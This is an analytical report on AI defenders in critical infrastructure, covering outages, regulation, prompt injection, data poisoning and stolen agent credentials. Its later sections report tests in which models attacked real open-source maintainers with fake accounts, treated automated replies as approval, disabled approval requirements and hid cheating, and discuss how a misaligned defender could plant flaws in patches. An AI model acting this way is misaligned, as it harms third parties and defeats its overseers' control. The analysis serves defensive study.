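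The published facts about the two largest outages give the theory little support. Microsoft traced its defect to a network capacity upgrade in July. It did not say why it made the later network change that exposed the defect, so a security motive remains possible. The FAA was replacing old equipment. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* goes too far in blaming AI for the whole series. CityNews doubts that the failures form a single wave, and PYMNTS's *Chase, Microsoft and FAA Meltdowns Hand AI Its Big Moment* calls the three failures in its title unrelated.

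Patching has increased, although reports give different numbers. The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. @IT counted 1,093 in that month's main release. It left out flaws in the Edge browser and other products that Microsoft had disclosed before release day, which probably explains most of the difference. Entrepreneur's figure of about 1,400 is for October, the record month.

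The comparisons with 2025 also differ because they use different baselines. Entrepreneur's numbers show a roughly eightfold increase from about 170 fixes in October 2025. Qualys's 2026 total is slightly smaller, but its growth looks much faster because its ratio implies only about 60 fixes in November 2025. @IT found around 1,000 fixes in each of three consecutive months, which is better evidence of a lasting change than either ratio. Microsoft attributes the growth partly to its own use of AI to search Windows for flaws.

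More fixes mean more chances to break something, even if engineers take the same care over each one. Suppose each fix has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a serious outage. The chance of at least one such outage is then 0.06% in a month with 60 fixes and about 1.2% in a month with 1,200. Customers receive many of these fixes together in one large Windows update, so they can't easily install the urgent ones without the rest.

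Most of the flaws may not need such haste. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted 100,000 public disclosures in 2026 and knew of attacks using 1,363 of them, or about 1.4%. Some of the others will be exploited later, and attackers may have ignored some because they were patched promptly. But when nobody is exploiting a flaw, the infection rate in the staging formula is close to zero, so delaying the patch by a day to test it adds little risk. Severity ratings are a poor guide to which flaws are urgent. Microsoft rated 63 of November's fixes as critical, but gave only a moderate rating to an Outlook flaw that attackers were already using.

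### What regulators require of suppliers

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising shared suppliers. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to record their technology suppliers, consider whether they depend too heavily on one, and plan how they would leave any supplier that supports an important function. The firms must also test their systems and report major incidents.

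DORA also lets European supervisors designate a supplier as critical to the financial sector, inspect it and recommend changes. They can fine a supplier that refuses to give them information. If it rejects their recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms suspend their use of the service. This threat would be hard to carry out against a sensor that thousands of banks' computers depend on. The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, but not CrowdStrike or any other specialist in endpoint security.

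Britain's critical third parties regime took effect in the same month as DORA. Suppliers that the Treasury designates must identify what their services depend on, test whether they could keep serving financial firms through a severe disruption, and report serious incidents to regulators and customers. By January 2026, a year after the rules took effect, the Treasury had still designated no suppliers, and a parliamentary committee criticised the delay.

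Supervision can't prevent every outage. Google had been on the EU's list for almost a year when, on 20 October 2026, a power failure at a London data centre disrupted 38 Google Cloud services. This in turn disrupted card payments and transfers across Europe at Revolut, a financial company.

The two regimes do not cover hospitals, airlines or power companies, which benefit only when a measure for banks also helps a supplier's other customers. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires many of these organisations to manage the risks from their own suppliers. But a small hospital has little power to change how a global vendor releases updates, and may not know which sensor other hospitals use.

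Neither DORA nor the British regime limits how many customers a vendor may update at once or sets a minimum wait between stages of a rollout. Microsoft's partner programme comes closer by requiring security vendors to release updates gradually. But Microsoft competes with those vendors and sets the programme's terms, so an independent regulator would be better placed to decide whether the rule is strict enough and whether Microsoft follows it too.

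## How AI defenders in critical infrastructure can fail

Engineers designed staged rollouts and second approvals for software whose possible actions they could list in advance, but an AI defender built on a language model can choose its own next step. By late 2026, several companies were selling AI agents that investigate attacks and, with permission, change settings or disconnect machines from the network. The damage such an agent can do depends largely on that permission.

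### What AI defenders were allowed to do in late 2026

Microsoft's Security Copilot agents work inside the consoles for Defender, Intune and other products. Microsoft says the agents analyze data and generate recommendations, and may take limited actions if a user or administrator approves. It also says that the customer's administrator installs each agent and sets its access, and that the customer decides how much autonomy to grant.

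Each agent also needs an identity to sign in with. An administrator can create a separate identity for it or let it use an employee's account, which gives it that person's access while it is active. If the employee is a senior administrator, an agent meant only to read alerts may also be able to change accounts. Microsoft offers separate identities only for agents it built, so another company's agent has to use an employee's account. Microsoft's *Setup and Manage Security Copilot agents* adds that a Global Administrator must approve such an agent's access to data from Defender or Intune.

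In July 2026 Microsoft announced a more ambitious system, Project Perception. Microsoft's *Rethinking security for the age of AI* (2026) describes "red" agents that look for ways to break in, "blue" agents that investigate, and "green" agents that make repairs. Mechanisms called actuators carry out the agents' decisions through Microsoft's other security products. A public preview began on 3 August, and on 17 November Microsoft presented the product as Microsoft Perception. Business Standard's *Microsoft Perception joins AI cybersecurity push by OpenAI, Anthropic, more* lists what customers could use by then:

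| Agent or function | What it does | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert Triage, Attack Investigation, Threat Intelligence | Assess alerts and investigate incidents | Generally available |
| Detection Authoring | Helps write detection rules | Generally available |
| Recon | Finds and confirms weaknesses | Generally available |
| Posture Prioritisation | Ranks weaknesses by urgency | Generally available |
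| Risk Reduction | Helps prioritise fixes | Public preview |
| Web App Pen Test | Tests web applications for flaws | Preview |
| Vulnerability shielding | Temporarily changes network access or permissions around a system that has no patch yet | Preview |

The finished agents mostly read, rank and write, while the function that changes network access is still in preview. That is a sensible order of release, but writing detection rules can still do damage, because sensors act on rules automatically. In 2010, a mistaken rule made McAfee's software disable Windows XP machines.

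Customers choose which Perception actions need approval. A sequence of actions can start automatically when an incident meets conditions they have set, but Microsoft says that staff must approve high-impact actions. CrowdStrike lets its customers choose full autonomy. Its Charlotte AI assistant sorts alerts, and in 2025 the company claimed that Charlotte's verdicts matched its own analysts' more than 98% of the time. At that rate, an organisation with 1,000 alerts a day could get up to 20 wrong verdicts a day.

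Some security software acted automatically before these agents existed. Defender's attack disruption function can contain machines and disable accounts without waiting for a person, and Petri's *Ignite 2025* (2025) reports that Microsoft was extending it a year before Perception's release. That function picks from a short list of actions, whereas an agent can combine tools in ways its developers did not plan.

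Microsoft's Perception, OpenAI's Daybreak and Anthropic's Mythos are different kinds of thing, although Business Standard presents Perception as Microsoft's answer to the other two. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gave selected organisations access to the Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in important software. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives defenders access to its models' cyber capabilities. Neither programme by itself puts an agent in charge of a hospital's computers. If a model in one of these programmes proposes a bad patch, the software's developers can still catch it in their normal tests.

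Benchmark scores are weak evidence of how safely an agent would act on live systems. Microsoft reports that its vulnerability-finding tool scored 96% on CyberGym, which tests whether a tool can produce an input that crashes a given program. The United Nations University (UNU) points out that such a result does not show that a system can avoid false positives or safely repair machines in use.

### Why control systems are different

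Perception draws its information mainly from office and cloud products. Power companies, water companies and railways have office networks too, where an AI defender can do the same work as in a bank. They also use control systems, often called operational technology, to operate physical equipment. In a pumping station, for example, a small industrial computer reads the water level in a tank and starts or stops the pumps.

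Disconnecting a suspicious PC, which is usually safe in an office, may leave a pumping station's pumps running while the operators can no longer see the water level. In such facilities, availability and physical safety therefore come before secrecy. The safe response to a suspected intrusion depends on what the equipment is doing at that moment, which a defender can't determine from network traffic alone.

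A power station can also take hours to return to full output after a restart, and an operator may have to inspect equipment by hand before starting it again. Industrial controllers often stay in use for 20 years or more. Many can't run a security sensor, and some stop responding when a security scanner sends them unexpected traffic. Operators therefore often give monitoring tools only a copy of the network traffic. An AI defender that receives only this copy can still give bad advice, but it can't stop a pump itself.

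An AI defender can disrupt physical operations even if it is kept on the office network. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, shut down its pipeline after ransomware hit its business computers. An AI defender that isolated a billing or scheduling server could lead an operator to do the same.

In December 2025, CISA, Australia's signals intelligence agency and partner agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies ask operators to understand the risks of AI, check that they have a good reason to use it in a control system, set up governance and testing, and keep people overseeing the AI and make sure it can fail safely. They advise against letting language models make safety decisions. They also recommend sending data out of the control system for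 analysis without giving the AI a standing connection back in.

The last recommendation is probably the most useful, because it still works if the model is wrong or an attacker controls it. It also rules out much of what vendors are selling, since an agent with no connection back can't isolate or repair anything. The guidance is not binding, so an operator who wants faster repairs can still allow that connection.

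Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave more general advice in December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that it told organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, to be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running, and to take offline any old system they cannot scan, patch or monitor. A water company may not be able to follow the last recommendation, because an unpatchable controller may run its pumps. It could more realistically disconnect the controller from other networks and leave it working.

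### A model update that changes behaviour everywhere

Many customers use an AI model that runs on its maker's servers, so one change to the model can reach all of them at once. The clearest public example is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

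OpenAI had tested the update and tried it on a small share of users, with good results in both cases. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement. The trial with users missed the problem because it measured whether they liked the answers, and many people like being agreed with. A security model with the same fault might accept an intruder's explanation for a strange login and close the alert. Nothing would crash, so a vendor that monitored only for crashes would consider the release successful.

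A model's behaviour can change even when its maker has not updated it. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's server infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. One fault sent requests to wrongly configured servers and, in its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to one model. Anthropic's regular evaluations did not reveal the problem clearly, and users' reports conflicted because the faults affected different people. Insisting on a fixed version of the model would not have protected a customer, because the version stayed the same throughout. Cloudflare's bot detector also failed without any change to its model.

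Microsoft says that Perception continuously selects the best model for each task, weighing quality, speed and cost. If the selection changes, a hospital's alerts could go to a different model without anyone at the hospital installing anything. Customers would need to rerun their own test cases regularly, including a few known attacks, and compare the verdicts over time.

### Hostile text in logs and files

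A language model receives both its instructions and the material it examines as text, and it has no completely reliable way to distinguish them. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in the material, an attack called prompt injection. Security logs are full of text that outsiders choose, such as file names, email subjects and the web addresses that visitors request.

Attackers have already tried prompt injection against AI defenders. In June 2025 Check Point's researchers described a malware sample that contained an instruction for any AI model examining it to report finding no malware. The instruction did not work on the models they tried, and the sample looked like an unfinished experiment. The same month, researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw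 and said it knew of no affected customers.

AI agents can also plant such instructions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people on the internet. According to CyberScoop, these actions included leaving hidden instructions where the agents expected other AI systems to read and follow them.

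The NCSC warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection. No equivalent of a bounds check can separate a genuine log entry from one written to manipulate the model. The better remedy is to limit what a manipulated model can do. For example, one model could read a suspicious email and pass on only "harmless", "malicious" or "unsure", while a separate program that never receives the email chooses the response. An attacker could still cause a wrong verdict, but could not make the system reset passwords. The drawback is that the second program lacks details that would help it respond well.

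### Tampered models, training data and tools

An attacker can alter an AI defender before the customer receives it. In July 2025 someone inserted instructions to delete users' files and cloud resources into Amazon's Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. Amazon released the altered version as an official update to the extension, which had nearly a million installations. The company said that a mistake in the instructions had kept them from working and that no customer had lost anything.

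As with SolarWinds, the malicious content reached customers through a genuine release, but this attacker needed much less skill, only having to write a request in English and rely on the assistant to carry it out with its own tools. A scanner looking for malicious code could easily miss such a request.

Attackers can also compromise a model through its training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment in which they mixed malicious documents into the training data of several language models. About 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger, a phrase that made the model produce nonsense. This number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model). For the largest model, the documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text.

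The experiment used models much smaller than the leading ones, and it made them produce nonsense, which is a simpler behaviour than ignoring a particular intruder. It still undermines the idea that a large training set dilutes a small amount of bad data. A hospital would struggle to find such a trigger, because the model would pass every test that did not contain the phrase. In May 2025 CISA and partner agencies recommended that organisations record where training data comes from and use digital signatures to detect changes to it. Both measures help investigators, but neither shows that a signed document was written in good faith.

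### Stolen agent credentials

An attacker who steals an AI agent's credentials can use its access without having to manipulate the model. In August 2025, attackers obtained access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. They used the tokens to copy data from more than 700 organisations' accounts with Salesforce, which stores customer records. The victims included security companies such as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks.

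The thieves could take data because the chat agent needed to read customer records. A credential stolen from an AI defender could let attackers disable accounts or cut off servers. They might act before anyone revoked the credential, since attackers in the ConnectWise campaign sometimes gained privileged access in less than three hours.

An agent needs tighter limits than an ordinary backup application because it is harder to specify in advance what it should do. Microsoft (2026) notes that agents link actions across several systems without a person explicitly approving each step. Creating an administrator account would be strange for a backup service, but an AI defender may have a good reason to do it during an attack, so investigators would find it harder to separate an attacker's commands from the agent's. Microsoft has announced permissions that cover one task and then expire, but Business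 Standard reports that some of Microsoft's new controls for agents are still in limited preview.

### Actions outside the task

Conventional sensors usually choose from a few actions, such as allowing, blocking or quarantining a file. An AI agent that picks one of 20 tools at each of five steps can produce 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences, even before counting the machines and accounts that each step might affect, so testers can only try a sample. If the agent makes no serious mistakes in 30,000 random tests, testers can be about 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below 1 in 10,000. This holds only if the tests resemble the agent's real work, and attackers look for situations that the tests left out.

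Agents may also act outside their task. In the AISI incident of July 2026, AISI reviewed 122 test runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

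AISI then built a simulation to measure how often models do this. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios in which a model had to solve a hard security challenge on a named network. Most began with a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed. Internet access appeared to be on by accident, but another AI model generated every reply, so nothing real was at risk. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block attacks.

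GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The title can mislead because the instructions in the runs behind the 29.2% figure listed the networks that were in scope but did not expressly forbid everything else. When the researchers added that prohibition in a separate test on the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble, complete attacks fell from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49.

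One clear sentence removed most of the bad behaviour, which is encouraging, and it is easy to add. But the remaining 8% is far too high for a system with administrator rights. Withholding the permission an action needs rules the action out, rather than just making it less likely as an instruction does.

The results are more worrying for anyone who relies on the AI asking for approval. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs. Nobody was there to answer, so the test software always sent the same reply, which told Astra to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, sometimes after reasoning that the message was automatic. An approval system should therefore refuse by default when nobody answers, and a separate program should enforce the refusal.

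The main doubt about these results is that Astra often reasoned that parts of its surroundings were simulated. A model that concludes that nobody can be hurt may act differently in a real network, and Souly and colleagues accept that this reasoning may have raised the number of attacks. They also found that Astra reported errors that did not exist. In one case it called a 64-character code fake because it had counted 63 characters. The attacks still broke the rules of the task, whether or not the targets existed.

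*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up in November, tested eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and Sol in 7%. Three later Anthropic models did so in 1% of runs or fewer, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their behaviour, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

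The researchers also replayed the July incident with changes to the model's notes. Even with 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, Mythos 5 continued attacking every time. When they asked it directly, it usually agreed that the attack would harm a real person. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Questioning a model about its rules before giving it access is therefore a weak test of what it will do in the middle of a long task.

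OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that one OpenAI simulation flagged 34 serious cases for Astra in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. These results are compatible with AISI's because AISI chose scenarios likely to provoke trouble, while OpenAI's simulation covered far more tasks. Astra's rate in the simulation was about one serious case in 1,600 tasks, so an agent handling 10,000 tasks a day at that rate would produce about six a day.

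Some of the flagged cases involved controls that customers would depend on. Astra used a service's credential to read private messages, changed a script to get around a safeguard on live systems, and in one case turned off the requirement to approve each action. An AI defender should therefore have no access to its own approval settings.

Staff also can't rely on an agent's account of what it has done. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. Järviniemi and colleagues add that a model's mistaken reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it, by making a forbidden action look acceptable. A log of the commands the agent sent, kept where the agent can't edit it, would be better evidence.

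### Whether several models give real diversity

A hospital could have a second model check the first one's decisions, which would help a great deal if the two made unrelated mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random from three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time.

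Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models also made similar mistakes across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend, and also found that models acting as judges favour the answers of models similar to themselves. The 60% was measured on exam questions, so it can't be applied directly to security alerts. But it does make it unsafe to estimate how often two models will both be wrong by multiplying their error rates, as Knight and Leveson found for programs that students wrote separately.

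Six of the eight models in AISI's November test tried to deliver malicious code at least once. They came from two rival companies, so changing supplier would not have removed the problem. However, the rate of attempts ranged from zero to 60% across the models, so the choice of model is still important.

Vendors also use several models for reasons that have little to do with checking. In Microsoft's vulnerability tool, a small model handles about 90% of the queries and passes the harder ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*. This saves money but offers little protection against a confident mistake by the small model, because a query it classifies as easy may never reach the large one.

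Agents that use different models may still depend on the same information. Perception gives all its agents one shared description of the organisation's machines, accounts and risks. If that description wrongly lists a vital server as a spare, two independent models could both reason correctly from it and still reach the false conclusion that disconnecting the server would do no harm. A check that uses other information or another method would add more protection than a third model. For example, an ordinary program could block agents from disconnecting any server on a list that a hospital's clinical staff keep.

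### A wrongly isolated hospital server

Suppose a group of five hospitals has one server that passes test results and medication orders between its systems. One night an engineer starts an unannounced data transfer, and the server begins to read thousands of files and contact machines it rarely uses. Ransomware might cause the same behavior, and the AI defender concludes that ransomware has taken over the server.

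If the defender is advisory, it sends an alert and the server keeps working. Two hours later, an analyst reads the alert, calls the engineer and closes the alert. If the defender needs approval to act, it wakes the analyst on call, who has 15 minutes to decide and will probably refuse after seeing which server it is. If the defender is autonomous, it disconnects the server at once. Laboratory staff start phoning in urgent results, and nurses can't see new orders. Someone has to work out that the security software caused the failure, confirm that the server is clean and reconnect it.

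An invented set of figures shows when each setting is better. Say that a wrong isolation stops the server for two hours at all five hospitals, a loss of 10 hospital-hours. A successful ransomware attack stops it for ten days, a loss of 1,200. Immediate isolation always prevents the attack, a 15-minute wait lets one attack in five succeed, and a two-hour wait lets through four in five. The analyst wrongly approves one false alarm in ten when woken at night, but none after a full investigation. If q is the share of these alerts that are real attacks, the expected loss for each alert is:

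- autonomous: 10(1 − q)
- approval: 0.2 × 1,200q + 0.1 × 10(1 − q)
- advisory: 0.8 × 1,200q

These leave out the disruption from isolating a server that really is under attack.

| Setting | Loss if 1% of alerts are real | Loss if 10% are real |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 9.6 hospital-hours | 96 hospital-hours |
| Approval | 3.4 hospital-hours | 24.9 hospital-hours |
| Autonomous | 9.9 hospital-hours | 9.0 hospital-hours |

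Approval is best unless real attacks make up more than about 3.6% of the alerts, in which case autonomy is best. The hospital group therefore needs to know how often this kind of alert is right on this kind of server, which it can't learn from a vendor's accuracy across all customers.

The case for letting the defender act on its own is stronger for an ordinary office PC, because a false alarm interrupts one person's work for a couple of hours, while a real infection can still spread. This supports Microsoft's decision to limit one of Defender's automatic isolation features to workstations. For the shared server, the group could also let the defender take a smaller action than full isolation, such as blocking the new connections but letting test results through. This would follow the NCSC's advice to keep critical services running.

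The main argument for letting AI defenders act without human approval is that attacks are fast. In December 2026 AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the better model's median time as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168. The network had automated endpoint protection, but no human or AI defenders were responding to the intrusion. A 15-minute wait for approval is less than 2% of 15.4 hours, so a hospital that detects an intruder early usually has time to ask a person. If it notices only when files are being encrypted, even 15 minutes may be too long.

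The calculation also treats false alarms as accidents. An attacker who knows that the defender will disconnect the server could imitate ransomware and let the hospital's own software cause the outage. The calculation covers only one hospital group, and if a model update caused the same error at hundreds of hospitals on the same night, it would do disproportionately more harm. A limit on how many shared servers the defender can isolate without approval would reduce both dangers, provided the defender can't change the limit.

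## Does a defensive purpose lower the trust an AI system needs?

The hospital group in that example might accept weaker evidence of good behaviour from its AI defender than from an AI built to break into networks, because the defender is there to protect patients. As a general argument, this has five steps:

1. A defender's job is to prevent harm.
2. If a defender fails, the worst result is harm left unprevented.
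3. An offensive system that fails can cause harm that would not otherwise have happened.
4. The less harm a system's failure can do, the weaker the assurance of its goals can be.
5. Developers can therefore give early powerful AI systems defensive work with weaker assurance of their goals than offensive work would need.

Assurance here means evidence that a system will pursue what its operators intend, for example from tests or from studying the model's inner workings. Such evidence is hard to get, and if defenders wait for it, attackers might get equally good models first. The conclusion follows well enough from the premises, so the dispute is mainly about whether harm that defenders fail to prevent is the worst result.

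### Writers who come close to the argument

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues for using AI to research how to make more advanced AI safe. He thinks a safe AI researcher as good as the top human experts would be easier to build than a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He sets a lower bar for the researcher because it is less capable and people can check much of its work, not because the work has a good purpose.

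Carlsmith also discusses getting this research from AIs that secretly pursue their own goals, which he calls schemers. He writes that the idea "should scare us", and would consider it only if people could catch sabotage, stop the AI from holding back its best work, and prevent it from escaping or manipulating anyone. A protective purpose can also increase the risk because, as he accepts, safety research may involve an AI in more dangerous subjects than narrower science would, including computer security and human psychology.

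Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours "defensive acceleration", in which developers speed up technologies that help defence more than attack, without handing more power to central authorities. In *d/acc* (2025) he asks for technology that keeps people safe without assuming that good people or good AIs are in charge, and he prefers AI tools to highly autonomous agents. Some of his favourite defences, such as air filters against pandemics, need little trust because they can't do much beyond their intended use.

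Buterin is more wary of defences that command other systems. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he replies to a scenario in which a misaligned AI kills almost everyone. He wants defences that protect potential victims directly ("armor the sheep") instead of hunting attackers, and warns that top-down defences "could easily be subverted by a powerful AI and turned into its offense". He supports putting defence first, but his warning implies that a failed defender can cause harm as well as fail to prevent it.

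Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies for the AI 2027 team that armour is not always feasible. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they can't give everyone body armour. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that stopping rogue AIs of human-level ability may take extreme measures, possibly including friendly AIs that people could no longer correct. If he is right, the most important defenders would need more trust than almost any other system.

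### Where the worst case comes from

The premise that a failed defender can at worst leave harm unprevented fits a smoke alarm with a dead battery, because the house is about as safe as it would be without an alarm. If U is the harm attackers would do if nobody stopped them, and D is the most harm the defender could do with its own permissions, then the worst case is roughly U + D. Unprevented harm is therefore the worst result only if D is zero.

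For most of the software that has caused large failures, D was far from zero. CrowdStrike's faulty update disrupted hospitals that nobody was attacking. TechTarget's *Global IT outage forces hospitals to cancel appointments* reports that Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, could not open its patient records and cancelled all non-urgent visits. Kaseya's management software delivered ransomware to its users' clients, and Stryker's console reportedly erased employees' devices. The damage in these cases depended on what the software was allowed to do and how many machines it could reach.

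Purpose matters when a system succeeds, because an offensive AI harms someone even when it works as intended. Its operators therefore need a legal and moral justification that a defender's operators don't. But an attack tool in a sealed test network can have a much smaller D than a defensive agent with administrator rights at 500 hospitals, and would then need less assurance against failure.

Attack and defence also require the same abilities. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Calif used AI to find a serious flaw in Java, a widely used programming platform, and then to build a working exploit for it. Oracle released a fix, but an attacker with the same tools could have built the same exploit and used it.

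### Reliability, security and alignment

A defender is reliable if it works as designed, secure if outsiders can't take it over, and aligned if it pursues what its operators intend. An AI defender could be reliable and secure but misaligned, for example if it skilfully protected its own access in ways that harmed the hospital.

The CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and McAfee outages were reliability failures. The Defender exploits, the SolarWinds compromise and the theft of ConnectWise's credential were security failures, in which intruders used the software to pursue their own goals. None of these was an alignment failure, because a conventional sensor or backup service has no goals of its own.

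These cases are still evidence of how much damage a misaligned defender could do. With the same permissions as CrowdStrike's sensor or Stryker's console, it could do at least as much harm as the faulty file or the intruder did. But the cases don't show how likely misalignment is or how well people would detect it.

A misaligned AI defender could also choose when to cause harm. Nobody timed the CrowdStrike crashes to increase the damage, but an AI with bad goals could wait until hospitals were full or until its operators had given it more access. It could also find a serious flaw and leave it out of its report. The nearest precedent is SUNBURST's delayed start, but people planned that delay, whereas a misaligned AI could devise such a tactic itself.

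Tests therefore provide much weaker evidence about alignment than about reliability. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that a defender has a fault that affects one task in 1,000 at random. A defender with that fault would have about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests, so if theirs passes them all, the engineers can lower their estimate from 1% to about 0.05%. Now suppose they think there is a 1% chance that the defender is misaligned and can recognise every test. Such a defender would pass however many tests they ran, so their estimate should stay at 1%.

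Real models probably fall between these cases, because they may recognise some tests but not others. This is why AISI could not tell how much of the improvement in later Anthropic models was real.

An AI can be misaligned without having a hidden plan. During AISI's tests, Mythos 5 went beyond what its operators wanted when it attacked an open-source project while working on a security challenge. Carlsmith considers it quite unlikely that the models available when he wrote were scheming. For the AI defenders of late 2026, overreach is a better documented danger than scheming, and testers have a fair chance of finding it because the AI makes no special effort to hide it.

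### Work that needs no standing access

Supporters of AI defenders can drop the premise about the worst result and still argue that much defensive work requires less trust. An AI can search for flaws, draft patches or prove code correct without standing access to a hospital's computers.

AI can make privileged software safer without being privileged software itself. In Anthropic's programme for open-source software, Claude models look for flaws in the code, and each program's maintainers decide what to change. The flaws that Anthropic (2026) has published include three in ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine. One was an arithmetic error in ClamAV's code for unpacking compressed programs, the same kind of code that contained the Defender flaw attackers exploited in 2021.

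This is a good reply, and D is small for such work, but a list of unpatched flaws is valuable to attackers. Anthropic at first publishes only a hash of each finding, which lets outsiders check the details later without learning them early. The model that found the flaw already knows the details, so it should work without an open internet connection. The reply also supports only particular tasks and doesn't justify an agent that can disconnect servers.

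### Checking patches by the thousand

Another reply is that people can check an AI's work before using it. Carlsmith expects cybersecurity work to be easier to check than the more philosophical parts of AI safety research. For example, a tester can check a bug report by running the input that supposedly crashes the program.

But the number of testers is limited. By 2 November 2026, Claude models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. At 6,376 reviews a year, the firms would need about five more years to review the rest, or less time if they reached that total in only part of the year that the figures cover.

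Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 3,225 of them without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. To Anthropic's knowledge, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087, or about one in eight. Some of the others were recent, and patches take time, but the maintainers were probably a second bottleneck, and the organisations that install the patches may be a third. Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, said the volume of changes to software systems had risen to between five and ten times its usual level, according to Inc. Russia.

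Patches are also harder to check than bug reports. One crash proves that a bug exists, but no single test proves that a patch has added no new flaw. Suppose a misaligned AI plants flaws in 20 of its patches and reviewers catch each one with a probability of 90%. The chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88, or about 88%

The reviewers would almost certainly catch some of the others, which could expose the AI. An AI that planted a single flaw would have only a 10% chance of success, but would be less likely to arouse suspicion if it failed, because reviewers expect honest mistakes. They rejected 367 of Claude's reported flaws. There is no reason to think that any of those were sabotage, but reviewers could mistake a deliberate error for an honest one like them.

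Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson, a researcher who commented on his post, disagree about how easily people would notice an AI holding back on defensive work. Davidson suggests asking human experts for their own list of the 50 most promising defensive projects. If they list a great idea that the AI missed, this would be some evidence that it is holding back. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could fund many impressive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it, and people would disagree about whether this was suspicious. Davidson's comparison works best for narrow tasks. Reviewers can plant known flaws in a program and count how many the AI reports, but nobody has a similar list of correct answers for a whole defence strategy.

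Formal verification is a stronger check, which uses a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. A proof checker, usually a fairly small program, confirms each step, so an untrusted AI can write the proof. Buterin hopes that developers will use AI to find bugs and verify code before they release it. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, objects that a superintelligence could exploit bugs in the checker or mislead people about what the proof establishes.

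With 2026 models, a bad specification seems the more likely problem. The official definition for CrowdStrike's detection rules listed one field too many, so proving that each rule matched it would not have prevented the 2024 crash, but proving that the driver never read past the end of a list would have ruled it out.

### Controls that still work against a misaligned defender

Companies already run imperfect software safely by restricting its permissions and watching for errors, and some of these controls would work just as well on a misaligned AI. For example, a separate program could limit device wipes to 100 an hour, whatever the AI's reasons for requesting them.

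Other controls depend on failures being accidental. A staged rollout would miss a misaligned defender that behaved well until it had reached every machine, just as it would have missed SUNBURST. A second AI used as a check helps less if the two can cooperate. Lukas Finnveden, also commenting on Kokotajlo's post, thinks several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate against humanity, though this is speculation about systems that don't yet exist.

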